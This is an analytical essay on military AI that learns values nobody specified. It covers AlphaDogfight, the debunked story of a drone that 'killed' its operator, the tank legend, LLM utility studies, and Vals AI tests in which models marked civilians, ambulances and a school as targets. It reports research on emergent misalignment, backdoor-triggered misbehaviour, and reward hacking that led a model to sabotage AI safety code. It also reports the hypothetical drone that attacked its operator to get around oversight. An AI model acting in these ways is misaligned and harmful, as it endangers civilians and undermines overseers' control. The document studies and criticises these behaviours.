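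The simulated gun had no trigger and automatically damaged any opponent inside an invisible cone, one degree wide, that extended 3,000 feet from the aircraft's nose. The cone was only about 50 feet across at its far end, so steady aim mattered a great deal. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second. Bell thought many rivals adjusted theirs fifty times a second, and Heron believed Falco's slower rate made its flying smoother. When two agents flew straight at each other, each had the other in its cone. Bell said Falco beat Lockheed's agent by holding its aim during the fractions of a second when Lockheed's slipped.

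Those rules favoured head-on attacks. Turning towards the opponent at once gave an agent the earliest chance to do damage, and the agent with the steadier aim won the exchange. Falco used the tactic throughout the final event in August 2020. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, counted 213 kills by Falco against other agents and 16 losses.

On 20 August Falco beat "Banger" 5–0. Banger was an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours and a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. DeMay and colleagues describe quick kills at the merge, when two aircraft first pass each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, and he still lost. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that Lockheed's runner-up also beat a graduate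 of that course 5–0 in match play.

The conditions favoured the machines. Falco received exact data on its own aircraft and its opponent's, which no real sensor provides, and Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset. However, Banger could change his tactics between fights, while the organisers did not let the agents learn during the event. Falco was therefore a frozen system in the sense used here.

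### An unforeseen value or a missing constraint?

American pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 is head-on. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the distance limit prevents collisions and protects a pilot who blows up an enemy at close range from flying into the debris and losing an engine. The simulator had neither limit, and Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before veering away. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft routinely broke the limits, which means the human pilot did too.

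Banger still thought the missing rules had hurt him. They wouldn't apply in real combat, but years of obeying them had left him uncomfortable with flying so close or taking such a shot, and the agent exploited this. Falco had no such habit. Its training gave it a strong reason to avoid the enemy's gun, because being shot down lost it the fight, but no comparable reason to stay 500 feet away. The Center for Public Integrity's explanation, that Falco lacked a self-preservation instinct, is therefore too broad.

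Falco's choices about distance in AlphaDogfight show a missing constraint. The 500-foot rule had no weight in those choices because nobody had put it into the simulator. Similarly, the imaginary drone crossed the market to save five seconds because the people there had no weight in its choices.

The preference for attacking from the front is a better candidate for an unforeseen value. Pilots interviewed by another team said that the key to a dogfight was to get behind the opponent and stay there. But Falco may have attacked head-on only because this was the fastest way to do damage with that gun. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to offer the frozen agent many choices between a frontal attack and one from behind, with equal damage, speed and risk. If Falco still chose the front, the direction itself would be influencing its choice. Neither DeMay and colleagues nor Bell,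 in his comments to Aviation Week, mentions such a test.

Javorsek raised a third possibility. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* quotes him as saying that the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and that the fights had included some peculiar behaviour. If he was right, Falco's rule gave weight to a quirk of the simulator that nobody had thought about. That would be unanticipated value learning in the strict sense, but Javorsek offered it as a guess.

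Flying a real aircraft would expose an agent's reliance on a simulator quirk, because the real aircraft wouldn't have that quirk. DARPA (2020) planned for its next programme to move from simulation to small unmanned aircraft and then to full-scale ones, and from one-against-one combat to two-against-two. Johns Hopkins APL reports that an AI-piloted F-16 carried the Secretary of the Air Force in May 2024. That flight shows how far the programme had come, but it doesn't show what Falco had relied on four years earlier.

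It is also unclear how much the head-on attacks surprised Falco's makers. Bell attributed them to smooth control and broad training, and did not describe them as a shock. The clearest statement of surprise comes from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose team finished sixth. The team had interviewed fighter pilots, turned their answers into mathematics and rewarded its agent for doing things right. GTRI (2020) reports that the agent nevertheless began to learn behaviours the researchers had not taught it, which the engineer Eric Squires found a pleasant surprise. He mentioned aggressive manoeuvres but gave no further detail. Reinforcement learning never shows an agent the desired behaviour, so untaught manoeuvres are the normal result, and we can tell little from this report about whether the agent weighed anything its makers would have rejected.

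The organisers had anticipated the general risk. An agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end of a fight, so developers may use expert knowledge to award points for good intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behaviour and can also keep an agent from finding the best tactics, because the developer has already fixed part of the solution. The laboratory preferred to start its own agents on easy fights and gradually make the fights harder.

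The contest had a minimum altitude, the "hard deck". By Bell's account, Heron's agents flew below it in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron noticed this and aimed for zero violations in the final. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to exploit the old weakness by taking the combat low, but Falco stayed above the limit. This example may be more useful to a developer than the head-on attacks, because testing revealed an unwanted behaviour and further work removed it, at least for the fights that followed.

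Whether frontal attacks are unwanted depends on the use. Banger said that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy, but on a training flight, an aircraft following the same rule could kill the human pilot it was flying against.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, chief of AI test and operations for the United States Air Force, spoke at a defence conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater reported on the conference for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reproduced the society's report of Hamilton's remarks at length and presented them as an account of a real simulation.

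In Hamilton's story, the Air Force trained a drone in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites and missed out on points when the operator said no, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for this, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

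The simulation never took place. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the department had run one. Hamilton also corrected himself, saying that he had been describing a thought experiment and that "we've never run that experiment". He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Salon's *The military's big bet on artificial intelligence* reports that many people, including reporters, had believed the original version.

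The story is still useful as an exercise in scoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator refuses permission to attack four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60 points, while one that kills the operator and attacks every site scores 100. Deducting 50 points for killing the operator lowers the second score to 50, which makes obedience the better choice. But a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 100, because the deduction doesn't cover that. The developers could keep adding deductions, or they could award points only for sites the operator has approved. Under the second rule, the drone gains nothing by killing the operator or destroying the tower, because it needs the operator's approval to score.

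Training could produce the behaviour only under several further conditions. The simulator would have to contain an operator whom the drone can hit and a tower whose loss cuts the link. The drone would also have to be able to fire without permission once the link was gone, and to try the attack by chance often enough for the extra points to reinforce it. The War Zone, still treating the test as real, reasonably asked why the designers had only deducted points for such attacks when they could have blocked them, for instance by geofencing, which sets a software boundary that the weapon cannot cross.

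A thought experiment like this can show that a particular scoring rule rewards disastrous behavior. It provides no evidence on how often training produces that behavior, or on whether any military has written such a rule. Hamilton's job gives his opinion some weight, but he reported no data.

War on the Rocks' *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* argues that very little would have followed if the story had been true. Nobody would have been hurt, and the developers would have learned of a dangerous behaviour in time to try to correct it, which is why militaries test weapons. If they could not correct it, they could have reduced the risk in other ways or scrapped the project. The article adds that developers will have less reason to be open about failures if every failure that comes out leads to calls for a halt.

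Heron's trouble with the hard deck supports this argument, since it is a real case of trials catching an unwanted behaviour and developers fixing it. But the argument has a limit, because Hamilton's drone would have passed without penalty in a simulator that didn't include an operator, just as agents that ignored the 500-foot rule passed in AlphaDogfight's simulator.

The article is less convincing when it suggests that the drone's conduct may have some merit. It cites a "spontaneous doctrine test", proposed by two authors at the U.S. Army War College, in which testers put a robot in a situation it is badly equipped for and see whether it finds new ways to fight. On this view, a drone that gets around its operator has shown some creativity, even if designers must stop it from attacking friendly personnel. But the operator's refusal is an order about which targets the mission includes. A drone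 that treats that order as an obstacle has learned the wrong task, even if its way around the order is inventive.

### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the tank tale, the American army trains a neural network on photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. The network sorts them perfectly but fails on new pictures. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and those without in another. It has the same form as the example of the tanks that always stand behind a yellow fence, and lecturers have used it for decades to make the same point.

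*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern, traces the tank story through dozens of tellings and finds no primary source. The versions contradict each other on nearly everything. Some have the tanks photographed in sunshine and others under cloud, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attributed the mistake to a laboratory developing two rolls of film differently. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the mistake is discovered within hours or in front of visiting officers. One man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984. The earliest written citation is from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, introduced it as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year without calling it a legend.

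The tank story probably grew out of a suggestion by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk on a network that detected tanks in pictures, and had stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Gwern thinks the speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built an early layered classifier for an army project on tanks in aerial photographs. If so, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong, because earlier work on the project had used a processing step that removed absolute brightness. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports.

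So the most famous story of a military neural network failing may have started as a question about a network that worked. The army's secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from publishing the results that could have answered the question. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI, still lists the story as Incident 29, although one of the reports attached to the entry is a copy of Gwern's debunking.

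The underlying problem is still real. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for cars, trained on one image collection, scored 57% there and 36% on another. He finds this mildly comforting, since the classifier still recognised many cars, and argues that today's methods make a pure brightness detector unlikely. For example, developers routinely brighten and darken training pictures at random so that brightness stops being a useful clue. But that defence works only for cues that somebody thought to vary, so a classifier could still rely on the ground that the tanks always stood on. A recogniser in a weapon can also do great harm even if it still identifies many targets correctly.

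### How Gaak got as far as the motorway

Gaak belonged to an experiment by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which predator robots hunted prey robots at the Magna science centre in Rotherham. The best source is a newspaper report from the time, *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), which relies on Sharkey, who had turned his back for fifteen minutes, and on a motorist who nearly ran the robot over. Somebody had taken Gaak out of the arena and put it in a small makeshift paddock. Sharkey said it forced its way out, went down an access slope and through the front door, and reached the car park entrance. Neowin's *Robot makes a dash for its life*, relaying the BBC, gives the same route and also quotes a motorist.

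The gap in the barrier and the M1 motorway appear in the University of Oxford essay of 2016 but not in the 2002 report, so the story seems to have gained details as it was retold. Sharkey said the escape had "surprised us all", but he also had an exhibition to promote. The robots were on show at an attraction that charged adults £6.99, according to the NZ Herald. Neither account mentions a log or recording of what the robot's program was doing, so we can't tell from them whether anything it had learned in the arena played a part.

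### How much is public

AlphaDogfight is well documented partly because DARPA wanted an audience. It staged the contest like a sports broadcast, with commentators in a studio, and the final drew more than 440,000 views on YouTube. But DeMay and colleagues based some of their article on a longer final report to DARPA, marked "For Official Use Only". Aviation Week describes the league of agents and the total amount of training, but not the formula for Falco's reward, so an outsider can't work out exactly what reward Falco received for head-on attacks.

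Outsiders have even less information about weapons used in combat. The 2026 reports on drones over Ukraine describe what the weapons hit and what investigators found in the wreckage, but not what Russian or Ukrainian developers saw during training, when they would first notice unexpected behavior.

Secrecy also skews which cases become public. An agency may hide a failure because it is embarrassing, or hide a success because it is useful, as the army did with Kanal's tank detector. Stefanek issued her denial for the Department of the Air Force, so it does not cover the other services, contractors or other countries. Outsiders don't know how many systems militaries have trained or how many of them behaved oddly in tests, so they can't use the public cases to estimate how common such surprises are. They would expect to find about this much published evidence whether surprises were rare or were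 common but developers fixed them in secret.

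## Do general-purpose AI models carry values that nobody wrote down?

The systems described so far each learned one job, such as spotting a vehicle or winning a dogfight. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude also learn about wars, nations and whose deaths make the news. If that training gives a model priorities its developers never specified, an army that adopts the model to read satellite photographs gets those priorities too.

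Armed forces are already adopting these models. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications during the 2026 American war with Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the White House. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since disagreed over terms of use. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon's platforms no longer use Anthropic's models except for some intelligence work, while OpenAI, Google and xAI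 have agreements for classified use.

General-purpose AI models seldom control weapons directly. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, notes that these models are hard to use for real-time targeting because they respond slowly and drones carry limited computers. The models matter earlier, for instance when an analyst asks one which of forty buildings in a photograph deserve a closer look.

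### From paired choices to a price on lives

Asking a model whether it values all lives equally reveals little, because developers train it to give the approved answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred models' priorities from thousands of choices between pairs of events. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time by replying "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, so they could measure how often a model chose each event.

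They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce those frequencies. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals one half when the two means are the same and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

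No such numbers could fit the choices of a model that picked the kayak over a horse, the horse over a parrot and the parrot over the kayak. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles like this in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled, and the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately as models grew.

To compare lives, they offered different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

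U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

Here b_X is the utility of a single life, since ln(1) = 0, and a_X sets how quickly utility rises with the number of lives saved. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To illustrate how such a figure arises with invented coefficients, let a be 0.5 for both countries, and let b be 0 for the United States and 1.15 for Japan. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.15. N American lives have the same utility when 0.5 · ln(N) = 1.15, so ln(N) = 2.3 and N is about 10. The model should choose each side equally often at that number. With one life on each side and a variance of 0.5 for each outcome, it would pick the Japanese life in Φ(1.15), or about 87%, of its answers.

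Mazeika and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o how many Americans one Japanese person is worth, and they note that a direct question may produce a denial of any such preference. The ratio can also change with the number of lives compared. If Japan's slope were 0.6 instead of 0.5, 100 Japanese lives would equal about 2,500 American ones, or 25 for each Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues obtained similar figures for other groups. In GPT-4o's answers, one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. Presumably nobody at OpenAI specified these rates. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different companies' models became more similar as the models got larger. They suspect that overlapping training texts are the cause, but did not test this.

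Nationality is a consideration in these choices because changing only the country changes the answer. To count as a value in the sense used here, it must also have a stable weight.

### Whether the price survives a change of task

To check whether the models' rankings were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, renamed the options and put long software logs before the question. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it ranked the outcomes much the same way each time.

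The order of the options did matter when two outcomes were close in utility. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A" whichever outcome stood there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the utilities fitted the averaged answers better. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat the habit as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. That is plausible, but an analyst who asks only once which of two buildings to choose could still get a recommendation for the first merely because it was listed first.

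Wording may also affect a model's choices, since people choose differently when the same outcome is worded differently. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) includes a choice between two treatment programmes in which the experimenters reword an option originally described as saving 100 people.

A more serious challenge concerns the task the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same paired questions to five models but varied the task. In one version the model was given only the question, as in *Utility Engineering*. In the others it had to choose between A and B to complete a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script it was writing. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

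The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the exchange rates changed. The median shift in a rate, such as the number of lives in one region that equal one life in another, was a factor of 2.47. The logarithmic curve helps explain how the rates can change this much while the order holds. In the invented example above, a shift of only 0.45 in the utility of a Japanese life changes the exchange rate by a factor of e^(0.45/0.5), or about 2.5. That would turn a rate of ten lives into four or twenty-five, depending on the direction of the shift, but it need not alter the ranking of major outcomes.

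Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. They compared the rankings from every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive, with 15. When asked the question without any task, all five models leaned more towards the rich countries of the Global North than they did on average. An auditor who asks only the bare question would therefore get a result near one end of each model's range.

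So a model can have a preference that no developer specified without assigning one fixed value to each nationality. This is little reassurance to a military user, because none of the five tasks was military and we don't know what rates the same models would apply when ranking strike targets. Those rates could as easily be more lopsided than the published ones as less lopsided.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

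It is also unclear whether these preferences affect anything besides the answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the measurement on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. They again found coherent rankings, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

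Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model's writing changed with the outcome offered as a prize. Each model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if its piece won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces and were not told which was which.

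The piece written for the favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives made no difference. The judges could detect better work, since pieces written after the models were simply told to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something generally harmful. Those pieces won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written from prompts that named no cause.

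Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a preference of this sort is not a desire that drives behaviour, and that misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. This is somewhat reassuring for models that plan and act over long periods, although they did not test the latest frontier models. It is much less reassuring for a targeting tool, because an analyst asks the tool to choose or rank, and the preferences do show up in that setting even if they don't make a model try harder for the sake of one nationality. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to this case. Models' measured preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

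### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Wargames test sequences of choices that affect one another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender, through diplomatic and conventional steps, to all-out nuclear war.

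Payne ran 21 games, and in 95% of them at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The ladder also included several concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so here too the circumstances of the task changed a model's apparent priorities.

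Probably nobody trained these models never to concede. They may refuse to concede because of the texts they learned from, since writers on nuclear strategy dwell on resolve and escalation, or because the game casts each model as the leader of a threatened state. Human players in the same game might also have conceded rarely, and without a human group for comparison, we cannot tell from the 95% figure whether the models are more warlike than people. A military user can still learn from it that the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that such models readily express in conversation may have little effect on their choices once they are playing to win.

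### Narrow training, broad change

The preferences discussed so far came from a developer's ordinary training. A military contractor will often train the model further on a narrow set of examples of its intended task, and this can change the model's behavior well beyond that task.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for code and the reply supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The exchanges had nothing to do with ethics or politics. They then asked the retrained model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored user might try. On a selected set of eight such questions, a second model graded about 20% of the answers as misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave the user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned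 answers to these questions.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same faulty code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. This training did not produce the broad change. Faulty code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the change seems to have depended on the replies harming an unsuspecting user. Training made the harmful replies more likely, apparently in part by making the model behave more like a malicious character in general, since such characters appear throughout the text it first learned from. Researchers at OpenAI reported some support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters that grew stronger in the misaligned models, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored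 good behaviour.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain tag. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the tag was present and looked normal without it, which is a serious problem for anyone auditing a model for hidden objectives.

The size of the effect varies widely. A later account of the work in *Nature* (2026) reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates as high as 40% after training on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport, and shows the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. But these figures come from questions chosen to bring out the behaviour, and the retrained models answer most ordinary requests normally.

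In all these experiments, somebody deliberately prepared bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a case closer to an accident. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, which is ordinary reward hacking. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in unrelated settings. When the researchers asked it to help write code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

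That last result is useful to developers because it means the way they describe a task in training can affect how far its lesson spreads. A contractor who trains a general-purpose model on strike footage rewards it for marking people who are about to be killed by an explosion. Depending on how the examples present the work, the model might learn a narrow professional skill or a broader indifference to people. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on this.

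### Fourteen models and a battlefield

The most direct public evidence on targeting comes from Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the American government. Its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

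The researchers used three sets of images. For the first, they built a 3D computer scene of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. The models had to draw boxes around military targets in frames from attack, bomber and observation drones. For the second, a model reported whether people were visible at a series of places. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model was then shown the aftermath. The third set consisted of real satellite photographs of Minab, a town in southern Iran where a school stands next to a military complex. The researchers did not ask any model to order a strike, which Vals AI says models typically refuse to do.

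Most models did the drone task when asked plainly. A separate NDTV article reports the share of responses that marked at least one target:

| Model | Developer | Drone responses marking a target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
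| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |

These percentages measure willingness, and a high one is not in itself a mistake, because the scenes did contain soldiers and armoured vehicles. More worryingly, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. No automatic filter blocked any request, and refusals did not hold when the researchers framed the same tasks differently.

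In the Minab photographs, Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military objective in 22 of 32 plain trials, at least twice as often as any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked it in the plain trials, although each did in some trials under a different framing. An American missile strike hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to Vals AI, the strike killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

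The test does not show that Claude chose the school in February. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the strike to human error and outdated information. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators found two main failures: the military missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and its systems did not exchange data. The building had once been part of the naval base beside it, and the legal forum Just Security reports that the two were separated between 2013 and 2016.

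That history also makes the 22 marks hard to interpret. Opus 5.5 may have failed to recognise the building as a school, as a human analyst with an old file might, it may have treated the whole block as one military site, or it may have recognised a school and marked it anyway. Only in the last case would it have given too little weight to the presence of children, since the other two are failures of recognition. A tester could distinguish these cases by asking the model in a separate conversation what each building is, and then editing the photograph to make the playground more or less obvious. The zero for OpenAI's models in the plain trials is also ambiguous, because a model that declines the whole task leaves the school unmarked.

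### The model that stopped

In one run, Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. Simulated explosives then hit all six. The model's next reply described its answers as the step that confirmed strikes on people, and continued, "I won't keep doing that, and I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner."

The change in behaviour is evidence that the casualties were a consideration for this model, because the task was the same as before and the only change was that the conversation now included pictures of them. The casualties gained enough weight to stop the model only after six people had been hit, so their weight must have been smaller in a single request with no earlier strikes to look back on. The word "troubled" is not evidence that the model felt anything, because a model trained on human writing will produce such words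 where a person would.

Most of the models continued the survey. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received a picture of the aftermath at one location, its reasoning described a scene with casualties and added that this was fine, and its reply reported a person visible there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations, although it received a picture of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. OpenAI's models had left the school unmarked in the plain trials, yet one of them finished the survey, while Opus 5.5, which had marked the school most often, was among the models that stopped. A single score for how much a model "values civilians" would not show this pattern, which agrees with the finding of Trhlik and colleagues that the task shapes the preference.

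### Why one company's models changed

The largest change over time was in responses to the satellite images. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%.

Jaff and Ozerov connect Anthropic's rise with the constitution it published on 21 January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. They point out that it drops the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness, and Bloomberg's report describes the revision as more supportive of national-security work. If they are right, this is an odd case of a value that nobody wrote down, because Anthropic did write the document, but nothing in the public accounts suggests anyone there intended Claude to mark schools.

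The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on the order of events, and much besides the constitution changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. The newer model may be better at finding objects in satellite photographs, or Anthropic may have trained it to refuse less often in general after users complained of needless refusals. Grok's figures also changed by a large amount, and Anthropic's constitution played no part in that, so such changes evidently have other causes too. Anthropic could test the idea by training two copies of one model that differ only in the version of the constitution, but outsiders cannot. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's question about the effect of the change.

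Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". It said that the uses in the examples clearly break its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that it had begun developing further safeguards before the report came out. A company spokesperson added that the tests assess Claude's image recognition, not its competence in real military operations, and repeated Anthropic's position that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that it prohibits the uses Vals AI simulated, suspends accounts that break its policies, and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones and drone software.

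Both replies are mostly about who may use the models. Banning an account does not change what the model would mark for an approved user, such as a defence ministry, although Anthropic's promised safeguards and OpenAI's planned updates to its models' behaviour might. Anthropic's point about competence is fair, and Vals AI makes a similar one. Vals AI's researchers did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real military procedures. They left out legal checks and human oversight, and had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments, which might behave better or worse.

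The study's most immediate relevance to autonomous weapons may be in how training data is labelled. According to UA.News, the researchers regard the mass labelling of combat footage as a nearer risk than a general-purpose model in a drone. A developer with a million frames to label for a drone's small recognizer would gladly let a large model label them. If the large model's mistakes are random, training tends to average them out. But if it marks ambulances whenever they stand near a trench, the small network gets its best score by learning to do the same. The drone would then carry a rule about ambulances that its developers never wrote, learned from a model that another company made for other purposes.

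## Could a learning weapon acquire restraint or refuse an order?

Training can produce restraint in the same way that it produces errors. Suppose developers train an attack drone in a simulator, where it earns points for hits and loses a few for each miss. Missiles miss more often in cluttered scenes, so the drone learns to hold fire there. Markets are cluttered, so it holds fire at most of them. If nobody specified or foresaw this, it is a welcome case of unanticipated value learning. But the drone's restraint depends only on clutter, so it would not protect a family crossing an empty field.

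No public report describes a fielded weapon that learned restraint. The closest observed case is the general-purpose model that stopped marking people after it received pictures of simulated casualties, but it was answering questions about images. Hope that weapons could learn restraint rests mostly on legal arguments and on prototypes that have run only in simulation.

### Hua's case against the human override

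International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Many lawyers think this means a person must approve each attack or at least be able to stop it. Hua (2020) disagrees in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, arguing that the duty exists to protect civilians, so the law should require human supervision only where it reduces harm to them.

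In Hua's example, a learning weapon plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and picks target Y, which looks like the lawful choice because it fits a familiar pattern. But some detail makes this case different, and striking Y causes more civilian casualties than striking X would have. (The printed example gives Y fewer than ten casualties, which must be a slip, because the override would then have helped.) On these facts, Hua says, the duty of constant care would require the army to exclude the supervisor.

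Hua also derives a stricter legal standard from the principle of military necessity, which permits only the harm needed for a legitimate military purpose. Soldiers under fire can't compare every target, weapon and angle, so they are legally required to do only what is feasible. A machine could compare far more options, and Hua thinks that programming it to look for the most lawful one would cost almost nothing extra. Since more is feasible for the machine, the legal standard for it should be higher. The lawyer Alan Schuller had earlier proposed requiring only that a weapon's compliance with the law be reasonably predictable. Hua keeps this as a minimum and adds that developers must make compliance as probable as feasible.

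The example works only because the reader knows the casualty figures and the supervisor doesn't. A recommendation that looks wrong may rest on something the supervisor missed or on a misgeneralized goal, and if the network is opaque, the supervisor can't tell which. If overriding a good recommendation causes five extra deaths and overriding a bad one saves twenty lives, removing the override saves lives only when the weapon is right in more than 80% of its disagreements with the supervisor. A high overall success rate doesn't establish that, because most of the successes may be easy cases in which the supervisor would have agreed.

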